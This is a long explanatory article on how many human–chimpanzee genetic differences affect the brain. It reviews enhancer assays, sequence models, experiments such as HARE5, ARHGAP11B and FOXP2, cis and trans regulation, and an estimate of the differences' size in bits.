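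An earlier paper, *Massively parallel discovery of human-specific substitutions that alter enhancer activity* (Uebbing, Gockley and colleagues, 2020), covered more than 32,000 human-specific substitutions in HARs and in enhancers that are more active in human tissue than in macaque or mouse tissue. About a third of the active enhancers in both groups differed in activity between human and chimpanzee. The team then isolated the effects of 401 individual substitutions, just over 1% of the total.

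Both of these experiments started with promising regions. Easterlin and Ahituv describe one that covered the whole genome. It tested 14,042 substitutions that separate living people from their extinct relatives, the Neanderthals and Denisovans, in embryonic stem cells, neural progenitors and bone-forming cells. Of the sequences around these substitutions, 1,791 were active in at least one cell type, and 407 of those differed in activity between the modern and archaic versions.

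| What the assay tested | Number tested | Number with a changed effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole HARs, in neural progenitors | 714 | 159 | 22% |
| Substitutions in HARs and human-gained enhancers, in neural stem cells | About 32,800 | 401 isolated individually | 1.2% |
| Substitutions since the split from Neanderthals and Denisovans, in three cell types | 14,042 | 407 | 2.9% |
| Short deletions in conserved DNA, in six cell types | About 10,000 | 800 | 8% |

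The percentages aren't directly comparable. A HAR usually has several changes, so it has several chances to differ. An assay in six cell types will detect more effects than an assay in one, and each group set its own threshold for distinguishing an effect from noise. But for single substitutions, the share with a measurable effect seems to be a few per cent at most.

### What reporter assays cannot show

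A reporter assay tests each sequence outside its normal place in the genome. In the genome, an enhancer may act on a distant gene, and that gene's other enhancers may compensate if one changes. The assay therefore cannot show which gene an enhancer controls, whether that gene's activity differs between humans and chimpanzees, or whether a difference affects the brain.

The assay can find activity that doesn't exist in the body. Whalen and colleagues found that it gave positive results for some sequences that brain cells keep tightly packed. It can also miss real enhancers. In one well-studied line of blood-derived cells, only 26% of the enhancers predicted from chemical marks were active in reporter assays. *Rare variation in non-coding regions with evolutionary signatures contributes to autism spectrum disorder risk* reports that 60.6% of HARs are longer than 200 letters, too long to fit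 whole into the usual design. In the same paper's tests of longer fragments in a line of mouse nerve-tumour cells, HARs were active less often than two other sets of candidate enhancers.

Most experiments so far have used cultured cells of one or a few types, while a developing brain has many types that change from week to week. An enhancer that matters for a few days in one layer of the cortex could easily show no effect in cultured neural progenitors.

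Gene activity also depends on the proteins that attach to enhancers, and these may differ between species. Whalen and colleagues put the same sequences into human and chimpanzee cells and found that the species of the cell made almost no difference for HARs. But in a comparison of human and macaque immune cells, reviewed by Easterlin and Ahituv, the species of the cell mattered about as much as the sequence. One change to a protein that attaches to hundreds of enhancers can alter the activity of hundreds of genes, so the number of genes whose activity differs between human and chimpanzee brains may be much larger than the number of DNA changes responsible.

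### Predictions from sequence models

Computer models can score changes that no experiment has tested. Researchers train a neural network on measured chemical marks and open DNA from many tissues until it can predict them from sequence alone. They then give it the human and the chimpanzee letter at the same position and compare the predictions.

Whalen and colleagues used a model called Sei to predict how every human–chimpanzee substitution in the HARs affects brain enhancers. They found 2,121 substitutions, or 16%, with a larger predicted effect than the average common variant in living people. About 9% exceeded the average new mutation in healthy people, and 61 substitutions, fewer than 1%, exceeded the average mutation known to cause disease. Many common variants also exceed the average for common variants, so the 16% alone doesn't show that HAR substitutions have unusually large effects.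 Sei's scores also matched the reporter assay only loosely where the group could compare them.

In 43% of HARs, at least one change is predicted to raise enhancer activity and another to lower it, though not always in the brain. For enhancers active in brain development, the figure is 14%. This suggests that some HARs changed so quickly because later changes corrected earlier ones. It also makes the number of changes that affect the brain ambiguous. If one substitution raises an enhancer's activity and the next returns it to its earlier level, undoing either one alone would affect the brain, but undoing both would not.

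Sequence models can also search for new enhancers. *De novo human brain enhancers created by single-nucleotide mutations* looks for stretches of DNA that are enhancers in the human brain but that a model predicts were inactive in the common ancestor of humans and macaques. A single changed letter could have been enough to switch on many of them. Macaques split off long before chimpanzees, so some of these changes must be shared with other apes. The result mostly supports the point about blind spots, since a single changed letter in previously unused DNA would never stand out as an accelerated region.

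Newer models use more of the surrounding DNA. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes in up to a million letters at a time and can predict effects on distant genes. That should help address a limitation of reporter assays, which test only short fragments, but a predicted effect in a human cell type doesn't establish how a brain would change.

### How many changes did selection favour?

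Another approach is to estimate how many changes spread because they were beneficial. The standard method compares divergence, the differences fixed between species, with variation, the differences among living members of one species. Mutation and drift affect both. A strongly beneficial change spreads too quickly to spend much time as a variant, so it adds to divergence but hardly at all to variation.

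For example, suppose a set of genes has 600 fixed silent substitutions, which leave the protein unchanged, and 300 silent variants among living people. That is two fixed silent differences for every silent variant. If the same genes have 100 variants that change an amino acid, drift alone should have produced about 200 fixed amino-acid changes. If there are actually 240, the extra 40 suggest that selection favoured about one in six of the fixed amino-acid changes.

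The method has mostly given estimates between zero and about 20% for human proteins. The estimates vary because slightly harmful variants can bias them in either direction. These variants can persist in a population for a long time without becoming fixed, which inflates the variation and hides beneficial changes. If the population used to be smaller, more of them became fixed by drift, and those changes look beneficial. With the earlier estimate of 10,000 to 50,000 amino-acid changes on the human lineage, 20% would be 2,000 to 10,000 favoured changes across the whole body, including the immune system and sperm.

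Researchers have not agreed on a comparable count for regulatory DNA. The evidence is usually about a set of regions, as with the HAQERs. Whalen and colleagues cite earlier work in which most HARs show signs of positive selection, meaning selection for change. If that is right, selection favoured at least one substitution in each of more than 1,300 regions. If it favoured a single substitution in most regions, and neighbouring ones spread along with it because nearby letters are usually inherited together, the total is somewhat more than 1,300. If it favoured several in turn in each region, the total is several thousand.

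None of these numbers is an estimate of how many differences affect the brain, because natural selection can favour changes that have no effect on the brain, and a change that does affect it may not have been favoured.

### Did brain genes evolve faster?

In 2004 Bruce Lahn's group reported that the proteins human brains use had changed quickly. It compared 214 genes with important roles in the nervous system with 95 housekeeping genes, which nearly all cells need for basic tasks. In the nervous-system genes, the ratio of amino-acid changes to silent ones was higher in primates than in rodents, and highest on the lineage leading to humans. The difference was much smaller in the housekeeping genes.

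Chung-I Wu's group disputed this in 2006 with a much larger set of genes active in the brain. These genes evolved faster in apes than in monkeys, and faster in monkeys than in mice, but so did most other genes. Relative to the genome-wide average, brain genes had probably evolved more slowly in humans than in chimpanzees, or at most equally fast. The disagreement was largely about which genes to use for comparison, and a broad average is a better baseline than 95 housekeeping genes. Wu's group suggested that the human brain had changed mainly through changes in gene activity and less through changes in proteins.

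The survey of more than 11,000 genes described earlier also fits the second view, since its strongest signs of selection were in genes for immunity and reproduction. Later work has mostly studied regulatory DNA. Easterlin and Ahituv describe an experiment with human, chimpanzee and hybrid cells grown into clusters that resemble early embryos. Changes in the DNA near a gene were less common than changes elsewhere in the genome that affected the gene, but they had larger effects on its activity.

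How fast brain genes evolved is a poor guide to how many differences could affect the brain. Thousands of genes are active in the brain, so their proteins could have accumulated thousands of amino-acid changes even if each changed slowly. A few dozen fast-changing genes could have accumulated only a hundred.

### Three cases

Nobody has measured how many of the differences affect the brain. Doing so directly would require changing each human-specific DNA letter back to its ancestral version and watching a brain develop. The evidence allows low, middle and high estimates, each based on assumptions that can be checked.

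The low case is 1,000. It assumes that the catalogues contain most of what matters and that a region usually has one important change. If the untested HARs are like the 714 that Whalen and colleagues tested, about 590 of the 2,645 have human and chimpanzee versions that behave differently in neural progenitors. Some of the 800 short deletions also affect brain cells, and a few hundred duplicated genes are active in the brain. Together these give 1,000 to 2,000 candidates. The low case uses the lower end because some of them will have no effect in a real brain.

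The middle case is 10,000 changes. There are 300,000 to 700,000 human-lineage substitutions in conserved DNA. If 1% to 3% of them affect the brain, about the share of single substitutions that changed enhancer activity in the reporter assays, the total is 3,000 to 21,000. This is approximate because it applies a rate from one set of sequences to another. But it includes changes whether or not they have many others nearby, and it can include changes to proteins.

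The high estimate is 100,000. In the assay that covered the whole genome, 2.9% of substitutions changed regulatory activity in at least one cell type. At that rate, more than 400,000 of the 14 or 15 million fixed substitutions would do so. Many of those effects would be small, would occur only in the artificial setting of the assay, or would concern bone and other tissues. If one in four affects the brain, which is a guess, the number is about 100,000. A large number is plausible because studies of living people show that traits such as height and the risk of schizophrenia depend on thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect.

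| Case | Brain-relevant differences | Share of fixed substitutions on the human lineage | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | About 1 in 14,500 | The catalogues contain most of what matters |
| Middle | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,450 | A few per cent of changes in conserved DNA affect the brain |
| High | 100,000 | About 1 in 145 | Many changes outside conserved DNA have small effects |

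Much of the gap between the cases comes from how small an effect each one counts. Counting only changes that have a visible effect on their own might give fewer than 1,000, while counting every change that slightly shifts the activity of one gene in one type of neuron might give more than 100,000. For most purposes 10,000 is a reasonable working figure, though it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

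## What do single differences do when they are tested?

The estimate of 10,000 brain-relevant differences comes mostly from tests of short pieces of DNA in cultured cells. To find out what one difference does to a brain, biologists have to change it and watch tissue develop. In *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, Song, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) know of only a handful of cases of anyone firmly linking a human-specific change outside the protein-coding genes to a trait of a cell or an animal.

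Researchers can't make such changes in human or chimpanzee embryos and raise the offspring, so they put human DNA into mice, or edit stem cells from both species and turn them into neurons or organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue). The most informative edits change only one DNA letter, from the human version to the chimpanzee version or the reverse. Many experiments instead delete or silence a whole enhancer, which shows whether the enhancer matters, but it may matter just as much in chimpanzees.

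### HARE5

The best-studied case is an enhancer called HARE5. *Human-Chimpanzee Differences in a FZD8 Enhancer Alter Cell-Cycle Dynamics* (Boyd, Skove and colleagues, 2015) started from the 106 HARs with marks of enhancer activity in embryonic brain tissue and neural cells. It tested six near genes thought to help build the neocortex, the layered sheet that covers most of the human brain. Three were active in the cortex of mouse embryos. Boyd's group chose HARE5 partly because it was active in all 15 embryos they examined, and partly because its neighbour, about 300,000 letters away, is the gene *FZD8*. The FZD8 protein sits on the surface of cells and detects Wnt proteins, which embryonic cells use to influence one another's growth. HARE5 is 1,219 letters long, and the human and chimpanzee versions differ at 16 of them. Ten of these changed on the human lineage and six on the chimpanzee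 lineage.

The group first attached each version to a different marker gene in mice. Ten days into development, just after the cortex begins to form, the human version was strongly active and the chimpanzee version only weakly. Two and a half days later, the human version was still producing 10 to 30 times as much RNA as the chimpanzee version. The exact ratio is uncertain because the marker genes differed, but an earlier comparison with identical markers also found the human version more active.

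Boyd and colleagues then gave mice an extra *Fzd8* gene under the control of either the human or the chimpanzee version. Neural progenitors took about 12 hours to divide in ordinary mice and in mice with the chimpanzee version, but about 9.2 hours in mice with the human version. Shortly before birth, the upper surface of the cortex was 12% larger in mice with the human version. One type of neuron, which forms in the middle of cortical development, was 14% denser, while the density of an earlier-forming type was unchanged.

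The increase in size is small for such a large change in speed. If all the progenitors and their daughter cells had kept dividing at these rates for two days, each original cell would have left about 16 descendants at the slower rate and 37 at the faster one. The faster division must therefore have been brief, limited to some cells, or offset by something else in the embryo.

Franchini and Pollard raised several objections. An extra gene is inserted at an unpredictable place in the genome, sometimes in several copies, and its position and the number of copies could each change its activity. The human and chimpanzee versions also differed at the six letters that had changed on the chimpanzee lineage, so those changes might have caused some of the effect. Nobody had measured whether *FZD8* is more active in developing human brains than in chimpanzee ones.

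The same laboratory, led by Debra Silver at Duke University, has since answered the most serious of these. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* (2025), Liu, Mosti and colleagues replaced the mouse's HARE5 with the human version in its normal position, without adding an extra gene. The mice had a larger cortex and more excitatory neurons. The change acted on radial glia, the stem cells that produce the neurons of the cortex. Early in development these cells made more copies of themselves, and later the larger pool produced more neurons.

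The group also edited human and chimpanzee progenitors and organoids, and found that four human-specific letters were enough to make the enhancer more active and the progenitors divide more. This is the strongest evidence that the human letters matter, because the edits changed little else. The mouse experiment is less precise because the group compared the human enhancer with the mouse's, which differs from it at many more letters, and didn't put the chimpanzee version into mice. One reviewer accepted this because the mouse and chimpanzee versions drive similar levels of activity.

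The journal also published the referees' reports on the first draft, which indicate the effect's size, though the figures may have changed before publication. One referee cites a cortex about 6% larger and an increase in neurons of 12.5–21.9%. Another puts the increase in size at 2–3%, calls it extremely mild, and points out that the neuron figures are shares of all cells, not counts. Mice without any HARE5 had brains 5–10% smaller than normal, so the enhancer already affected brain size, and the human changes adjusted that effect. The reports also note that each of the four letter changes raised the enhancer's activity by itself, which would be less likely if the changes had arisen without selection.

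Silver's laboratory has found a similar result for a second enhancer, HAR1984. In *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*, Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped the human and chimpanzee versions in organoids of both species and found that the human version promoted neuron production. Mice with the human version had a thicker cortex with folds in a few places, whereas a mouse's cortex is normally smooth.

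Other human enhancers have had smaller effects, sometimes changing gene activity without causing a detectable change in the body. When researchers replaced the mouse version of HAR2 with the human one, the activity of a nearby gene, *Gbx2*, changed in a way that suggested a role in limb development. But according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, researchers found no defects in earlier mice with human HARs.

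### HARs in human and chimpanzee neurons

HARE5 affects how many neurons form. *Comparative characterization of human accelerated regions in neurons* (Cui et al., 2025) tested whether HARs also affect neurons that have already formed. The researchers silenced 20 HARs in human neurons and the matching regions in chimpanzee neurons, then looked for genes whose activity changed. They used CRISPR interference, in which a guided protein blocks a chosen stretch of DNA without cutting it. Some of the HARs had different effects in the two species.

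One of the HARs they studied, HAR202, lies in *NPAS3*, a gene for a protein that controls other genes in the developing brain. Suntsova and Buzdin report that *NPAS3* has 14 HARs, more than any other gene. In an earlier zebrafish experiment, the human version of HAR202 was a weaker enhancer than the chimpanzee version.

Silencing a HAR doesn't test the effect of its human-specific letters, so the group also used prime editing, which rewrites a few letters at a chosen place. The main result, described in *So Fragile, So Human*, was that one variant in a region called HAR26 raised the activity of the gene *SOCS2* and made human neurons grow more neurites, the thin projections through which neurons send and receive signals.

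*Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (Gadye 2025), the university's press release, reports that human neurons grew several neurites in the dish and chimpanzee neurons only one or two, but that chimpanzee neurons grew more after the researchers added human HARs. Neurons in a living chimpanzee's brain have many branches, so the result must concern how quickly or easily neurites start growing. HARs contain fewer than one in a thousand of the fixed substitutions on the human lineage, so the release is wrong to claim that they make up a big portion of the 1% difference between the species.

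Song, Greenberg and colleagues describe a broader screen that deleted 409 HARs one at a time in neural stem cells. Only 15 of the deletions affected how fast the cells multiplied. We would expect a low rate if other enhancers often compensate for a missing one. The screen also measured just one outcome, so it would not detect a HAR that affects only wiring.

An important enhancer can contain a few human-specific letters that are not important themselves. *3D epigenome of glial cell types in developing human cortex* describes a HAR with one human-specific letter. Silencing the HAR lowered the activity of the gene *ROCK2* and made progenitors divide more. The researchers did not swap the letter, so the effect of the human change is unknown.

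### Duplicated genes

Song, Greenberg and colleagues put the number of human gene duplications at about 100. Only about ten of the new genes are known to be active, to be present in every human genome examined, and to have no common variants that would cut the protein short. Three of the best-studied affect how the cortex grows or how its neurons connect.

*ARHGAP11B* is a partial copy of an older gene. After the duplication, a single substitution created a new site where cells cut the gene's RNA. The cut removes 55 letters and gives the protein a different ending. In 2015 Wieland Huttner's group in Dresden activated the gene in the brains of mouse embryos. This increased the number of basal progenitors, cells that radial glia produce and that can divide again before they become neurons. The cortex developed folds in about half the embryos. The group later found that a reconstructed version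 of the gene without the substitution did not increase the number of basal progenitors. In 2020 the group put the gene into marmosets, which are small monkeys, and the fetuses had a larger cortex with more folds than usual.

*Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* explains that the deep layers of the cortex form first and the upper layers later, when basal progenitors produce a larger share of the neurons. Adding basal progenitors therefore enlarges the upper layers most.

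The *NOTCH2NL* genes are partial copies of *NOTCH2*. Chimpanzees and gorillas have related copies, but those don't make a working protein. In 2018 two groups found that the human proteins strengthen a signal that keeps radial glia dividing instead of turning into neurons. When one group deleted the genes from human stem cells, organoids grown from those cells made neurons earlier. Using human cells avoids the problem of testing a human gene in a mouse. But the experiment removed whole genes, and organoids stop developing long before they resemble a newborn's cortex.

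*SRGAP2C*, one of the truncated copies of *SRGAP2*, slowed the maturation of dendritic spines in mouse neurons and increased their number. Dendritic spines are the small bumps on which most excitatory connections form. Human neurons also have many spines that mature slowly.

Few of the other candidates have been tested this way. In *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis*, Rosas, Szombathy and Szigeti (2026) screened the 856 genes that Bitar and colleagues had compiled and found 36 with an established connection to dendritic spines. For many of these 36, the evidence concerns the ancestral gene, and the effect of the human change is unknown. Rosas and colleagues used an AI assistant for the first round of screening and acknowledge that it may have missed some genes.

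### FOXP2

*FOXP2* became famous because members of an English family with a mutation in it have severe difficulty with speech and language. Their mutation shows that speech depends on a working copy of the gene, but it is not one of the two human-specific changes, and chimpanzees also have a working copy.

In 2009, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues introduced the two human-specific changes into the mouse's own *Foxp2* gene. The mice were healthy, but Franchini and Pollard report that they made different ultrasonic calls, explored less, and had less dopamine in the brain. The basal ganglia, deep brain structures involved in movement and habit, depend on dopamine for signalling. Song, Greenberg and colleagues cite similar work on *NOVA1*, where a human-specific amino-acid change in the gene's protein altered the calls of mice. It is hard to know what a change in mouse calls implies for speech,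 which depends on learned control of the voice.

The evolutionary argument for *FOXP2* has weakened. In a selective sweep, a strongly favoured variant spreads so quickly that the DNA around it spreads too, leaving unusually little variation in that part of the genome. In 2002 Enard and colleagues found this pattern around *FOXP2* and concluded that a sweep had probably occurred within the last 200,000 years, around the time modern humans appeared. But in 2007 researchers found the same two changes in Neanderthal DNA. The ancestors of Neanderthals separated from ours several hundred thousand years ago, so the changes were probably already common by the time of that split.

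In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson, Brenna Henn and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger and more diverse set of genomes and found no evidence of a recent sweep. The earlier result had depended on a sample of 20 people that included few Africans. People outside Africa descend from a small population that grew quickly, and this history can leave a pattern that looks like a sweep.

Living people also have no Neanderthal DNA in a large region around *FOXP2*, although Neanderthals and modern humans interbred. Song, Greenberg and colleagues consider this consistent with an advantage for a modern human variant in the region. The two amino-acid changes can't be that variant, because Neanderthals had them too, and the region contains other genes. Selection may still have favoured the two changes much earlier. These questions about selection don't affect the mouse experiment, which tested what the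 changes do, not why they spread.

### Cis and trans changes

Most of these experiments start with a difference in DNA and look for its effects. Researchers can also start with the thousands of genes whose activity differs between human and chimpanzee cells and look for the cause. These genes fall into two groups.

A cis change alters a gene's own regulatory DNA, such as an enhancer, and affects only the copy of the gene on the same chromosome. A trans change acts through the rest of the cell, for example through a protein that binds many enhancers. A trans effect on one gene often begins with a cis change at another.

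To separate cis from trans effects, researchers fuse a human stem cell with a chimpanzee one, producing a tetraploid cell, which has four sets of chromosomes instead of two. Both species' genes are then in the same nucleus, surrounded by the same proteins. Researchers can tell which species' copy of a gene an RNA came from by small differences in its sequence. If the human copy is still more active than the chimpanzee copy, the cause must be cis, as *The gene-regulatory evolution of the human skeleton* explains.

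Suppose a gene makes 400 RNA molecules in a human cell and 100 in a chimpanzee cell. These are three possible results in the fused cell:

| RNA from the human copy | RNA from the chimpanzee copy | Cause of the fourfold difference |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | All cis |
| 200 | 200 | All trans |
| 300 | 150 | A twofold cis effect and a twofold trans effect |

Fusing two cells might itself change the activity of their genes. *Genetic studies of human–chimpanzee divergence using stem cell fusions* reports a test in which researchers fused human cells with each other and chimpanzee cells with each other. Activity changed at least twofold in 189 genes in the human cells and 181 in the chimpanzee cells, and only 13 genes changed in both. Two unfused cell lines from different people differed in the activity of 410 genes, so fusion affected the activity of fewer genes than ordinary variation between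 people does.

Song, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Human-chimpanzee tetraploid system defines mechanisms of species-specific neural gene regulation*, turned such cells into neural progenitors and excitatory neurons. They looked for genes whose cis differences might explain differences in other genes, and silenced candidates to see which other genes responded. In progenitors, cis changes to three genes, *TNIK*, *FOSL2* and *MAZ*, had widespread trans effects on genes involved in producing neurons. In excitatory neurons, the key gene was *POU3F2*, which has a cis difference and affects both how the neurons fire and the activity of genes that function at synapses, the contact points between neurons.

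Cis differences at a few genes can cause differences at many others. The experiment doesn't identify which DNA letters are responsible, though. The cis difference at *POU3F2* might come from one substitution or from a dozen in several enhancers. Silencing a gene also reduces its activity by more than the typical difference between species, which can exaggerate the effect on other genes.

Wang, Starr and Fraser (2024), in *Cell-type-specific cis-regulatory divergence in gene expression and chromatin accessibility*, point out that a cis change can adjust one gene in one type of cell. A change to a protein that controls many genes alters all of them at once, and some of those effects are likely to be harmful. This difference may explain why so many of the promising cases are in enhancers.

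### A few large effects or many small ones?

Franchini and Pollard's title asks whether a few non-coding mutations can make a human brain. The experiments show that a few mutations can measurably alter one:

| Difference | Mutations tested or involved | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| HARE5 | Four substitutions in cells; the whole human enhancer in mice | Progenitors divide more; mouse cortex about 2–6% larger |
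| HAR26 | One small edit | More neurites on human neurons |
| *ARHGAP11B* | One duplication and one later substitution | More basal progenitors and a larger cortex in mice and marmosets |
| *SRGAP2C* | A partial duplication of the gene | More spines, which mature more slowly, in mice |
| *FOXP2* | Two substitutions | Different calls and less dopamine in mice |

Tens of changes like HARE5 might account for a threefold difference in brain size, without thousands of smaller ones. If each enlarged the cortex by 6% and the effects multiplied, about 19 would triple its size. At 2.5% each, it would take about 45. This estimate is crude, because an effect in a mouse may be much larger or smaller in a human fetus, where the cortex takes months to form instead of days.

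The tested cases are not a representative sample, however. Researchers chose HARE5 because it had changed unusually fast and lay near a promising gene, and they tend to continue with candidates that give strong results. Small effects are also hard to detect in a few dozen mice. Song, Greenberg and colleagues consider it an open question whether a given trait evolved through a few large changes or many small ones, but they expect many adaptive changes to have small effects.

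Hybrid cells provide evidence for many small changes. In *The relationship between regulatory changes in cis and trans*, researchers grew fused human and chimpanzee cells into clusters containing 86 cell types and compared the two species' copies of each gene. For 13,842 genes, the copies differed in activity in at least one cell type. The experiment included more than 65,000 cells, enough to detect very small differences, and most of these probably have no effect on the body. Still, cis differences, which come from changes in the DNA near a gene, affect a majority of genes, so selection had many small differences to act on.

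Some of those small differences point in the same direction. *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type* used hybrid organoids to examine genes linked to autism, and found that the human copies tended to be less active than the chimpanzee copies. If 40 such genes differed and either direction were equally likely, the human copy would be the less active one in 32 or more of them about once in 11,000 attempts. Because both copies are in the same cell, a trans change can't explain the pattern. Most of these genes must have their own cis change, so the overall shift requires many separate mutations.

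Changes also work against each other, as the mixture of strengthened and weakened HARs in the reporter assays suggested. HARE5 speeds up the division of progenitors. The Allen Institute's *Sped up evolution may have molded the human brain*, however, describes a human-specific effect on another gene that slows the early growth of brain cells. Adding up the effects of individual changes could therefore be misleading.

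Franchini and Pollard expect most uniquely human traits to come from a combination of mutations in different places, and Silver told The Debrief, a news site, that many different mechanisms are critical to the human brain. The evidence fits a mixture of some changes with effects visible on their own and far more that make small adjustments. It does not establish that the changes with visible effects would be enough without the rest.

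### Learning

After the 2015 study, Boyd said that what ultimately matters is the trait under selection, "which for the brain is behavior" (*This is your brain on Human accelerated regulatory enhancer (HARE5)*, The Molecular Ecologist, 2015). The mice with the human enhancer had not yet taken any cognitive tests. Liu and colleagues have since recorded their mice's brain activity and found that regions of the cortex work more independently of each other. It is unclear whether this helps a mouse learn, and a referee suggested that it might reflect weaker connections.

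A few human-specific differences have made mice better at learning tasks. Mice with *SRGAP2C* had more connections between areas of the cortex and learned to distinguish sensations better than ordinary mice. Mice with *ARHGAP11B* did better on a test of flexible memory. In a 2014 study, mice with the two human changes in *Foxp2* learned a maze faster than their littermates, but only when they could use both landmarks and habit. *An ancient enhancer* links another accelerated enhancer, HAR123, to cognitive flexibility in mice, and finds that the human and chimpanzee versions lead to different ratios of neurons to supporting cells. Mice have HAR123 too, so this link doesn't show that the human version makes an animal more flexible.

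These improvements are real, but they are on tasks that ordinary mice can also learn. A change in alertness or sensitivity to touch could produce some of the improvements without changing how well the animal learns in general. None of the tests involves anything like learning a language or building on what other animals have discovered. An organoid has no senses or body, so it can't take a learning test of this kind.

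The species used for a test also matters. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same basic layout, but a mouse's cortex is tiny and has few of the basal progenitors on which some human changes act. A human change may do nothing in a mouse because the genes it works with are different, or it may have an effect it wouldn't have in an ape.

Testing one change at a time also misses the effects of combinations. Suppose one mutation lengthens the period in which neurons form new connections and another increases the number of neurons. Each might improve learning slightly on its own, or learning might improve a lot only when both are present. Ten differences have 1,024 possible combinations, and 1,000 differences have far too many to test. Song, Greenberg and colleagues describe a possible way around this in cells. The human and chimpanzee chromosomes in a fused cell would exchange pieces, so that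 each descendant cell has a different mixture. Comparing many such cells could show which pieces affect a trait and by how much. But this would work only for traits that a cell in a dish can have, such as its rate of division or number of neurites.

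## How many bits do the differences amount to?

The working estimate of 10,000 brain-relevant differences is a count of mutations, so changing one letter counts the same as duplicating a whole gene. Bits are a more even unit, but converting the count into bits requires deciding what "information" means, and biologists disagree. According to *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), some count any genetic variation as information, some count the entire genome, and others count only what a genome contains about the organism's environment.

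Three definitions of genetic information are useful for comparing humans with chimpanzees: the length of the list of changes, how much of the outcome natural selection determined, and the length of a description of what the changes do. For the same 10,000 differences, the answers range from about 26 kilobytes down to perhaps a few bytes (a byte is eight bits).

### The size of a patch

A software update can be sent as a patch, a short file listing what to change in the program. A genome can be described the same way, as a list of changes to another genome. Nobody has the genome of the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, but biologists can reconstruct most of it by comparing living apes. How long is the patch that turns this ancestral genome into the human one?

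The question can be stated formally using Kolmogorov complexity, which *Normalized Web Distance and Word Similarity* (2009) defines for a string of symbols as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the string given another string as input, here the ancestral genome. Nobody can compute either quantity exactly, as Pratas, Silva and Pinho (2018) explain in *Comparison of Compression-Based Measures with Application to the Evolution of Primate Genomes*, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit.

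A simple code for substitutions is a list of entries such as "skip 212,406 letters, then write T". If *k* changes are scattered at random among *n* letters, the list takes about

*k* × (log<sub>2</sub>(*n*/*k*) + 1.44 + 1.58) bits.

With 10,000 changes among three billion letters, the average distance between changes is 300,000 letters. Choosing one number out of 300,000 takes log<sub>2</sub>(300,000), or 18.2 bits. The distances vary, so the code must also allow for gaps much longer than the average. If the changes are scattered at random, this adds log<sub>2</sub>(*e*), or 1.44 bits per change, where *e* is about 2.718. Choosing the new letter, which can be any of the three that weren't there before, takes log<sub>2</sub>(3), or 1.58 bits.

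The total is 21.2 bits per change, or about 26 kilobytes for 10,000 changes. Writing out the full address of each change would take about 41 kilobytes. The list of gaps is shorter because it puts the changes in genome order, so it doesn't use bits to record an arbitrary order.

The patch is about 3 kilobytes for 1,000 changes and about 220 kilobytes for 100,000. For all 17.5 million substitutions on the human lineage, it is 23 megabytes, or about 19 if it includes only the fixed ones. The number of bits per change falls from 24.5 to 10.4 as the number of changes grows, because the gaps between them get shorter.

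Changes that occur in clusters can be encoded in fewer bits. The 1,596 HAQERs that Luo and colleagues found may contain about 100,000 changes within 1.7 million letters. Listing where the regions start and how long they are takes about 6 kilobytes. The changes inside them are only 17 letters apart on average, so each takes about 7 bits, and the whole patch is about 95 kilobytes. The same number of changes scattered over the genome would need more than twice as much, so the formula gives an upper limit for clustered changes.

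### What real compressors achieve

Programs that compress DNA provide a check on these figures. *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* (Silva, Pratas and Pinho, 2020) describes one called GeCo3. It moves along a genome and uses a neural network to combine the predictions of several simpler models into a probability for each possible next letter. The predictions are based on the letters before it and, if available, on similar stretches of a reference genome. A letter that GeCo3 gave a 99% probability takes about a hundredth of a bit to store, and one it gave a 1% probability takes almost seven bits.

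Two people's genomes differ at about one letter in a thousand, or three million places. The patch formula is simple, but its estimate of 4.9 megabytes for these differences agrees well with published figures. Silva and colleagues report that compressors can store one human genome in about 4 megabytes if another is available as a reference. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) also gives a few megabytes.

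With the human genome as its reference, GeCo3 compressed the chimpanzee genome to 3.52% of its original size. The original file used one byte for each of roughly 2.85 billion letters, so the result is about 100 megabytes. Without a reference, the compressed genome took 552 megabytes. The formula gives about 41 megabytes for the 35 million substitutions between the species. The rest of the 100 megabytes must come from indels, DNA with no clear counterpart in the other species, and the program's own inefficiency.

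That inefficiency can be large. Five programs compressed the same chimpanzee genome against the same human one, and their results ranged from 3.52% to 6.29%, or about 100 to 180 megabytes, with none of the variation due to biology. The result also depends on which genome is the reference. The gorilla genome compressed to 4.84% against the human one, while the human genome compressed to 5.19% against the gorilla one.

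About half of the 100 megabytes, or some 50 megabytes, would belong to the human lineage. This is about twice the 23 megabytes for substitutions alone, and almost all of it probably has nothing to do with the brain.

### Indels and duplications in the patch

A patch can include other kinds of change if it has a type of entry for each. Deleting a stretch requires its position and length. Inserting new DNA requires a position, a length and up to two bits for each inserted letter. A duplication requires only the position of the original, its length, and the position of the new copy. If each position is a full address of about 31.5 bits and the length takes 20 bits, a duplication takes 83 bits, whether the stretch has 200 letters or 200,000. That is roughly as many bits as four substitutions take in the middle case.

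The 6,000-letter LINE-1 insertion from the earlier example would take more than 12,000 bits to encode as new DNA. But LINE-1 elements are copies of each other, so the patch can instead contain an instruction to copy an existing one, which takes about 83 bits, and a list of the few letters that differ. An inversion takes about 50 bits, even if it covers millions of letters.

The human lineage has about 2.5 million indels, containing some 45 million letters. If half of those letters were inserted, each inserted letter took two bits, and every indel needed about 17 bits for its type, position and length, the total would be about 11 megabytes. It would be smaller if any of the insertions copy existing DNA.

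The 362 duplicated gene copies that are active in human brains would add little to the patch, less than 4 kilobytes. They could still matter a great deal, because the size of an entry does not depend on what the gene does.

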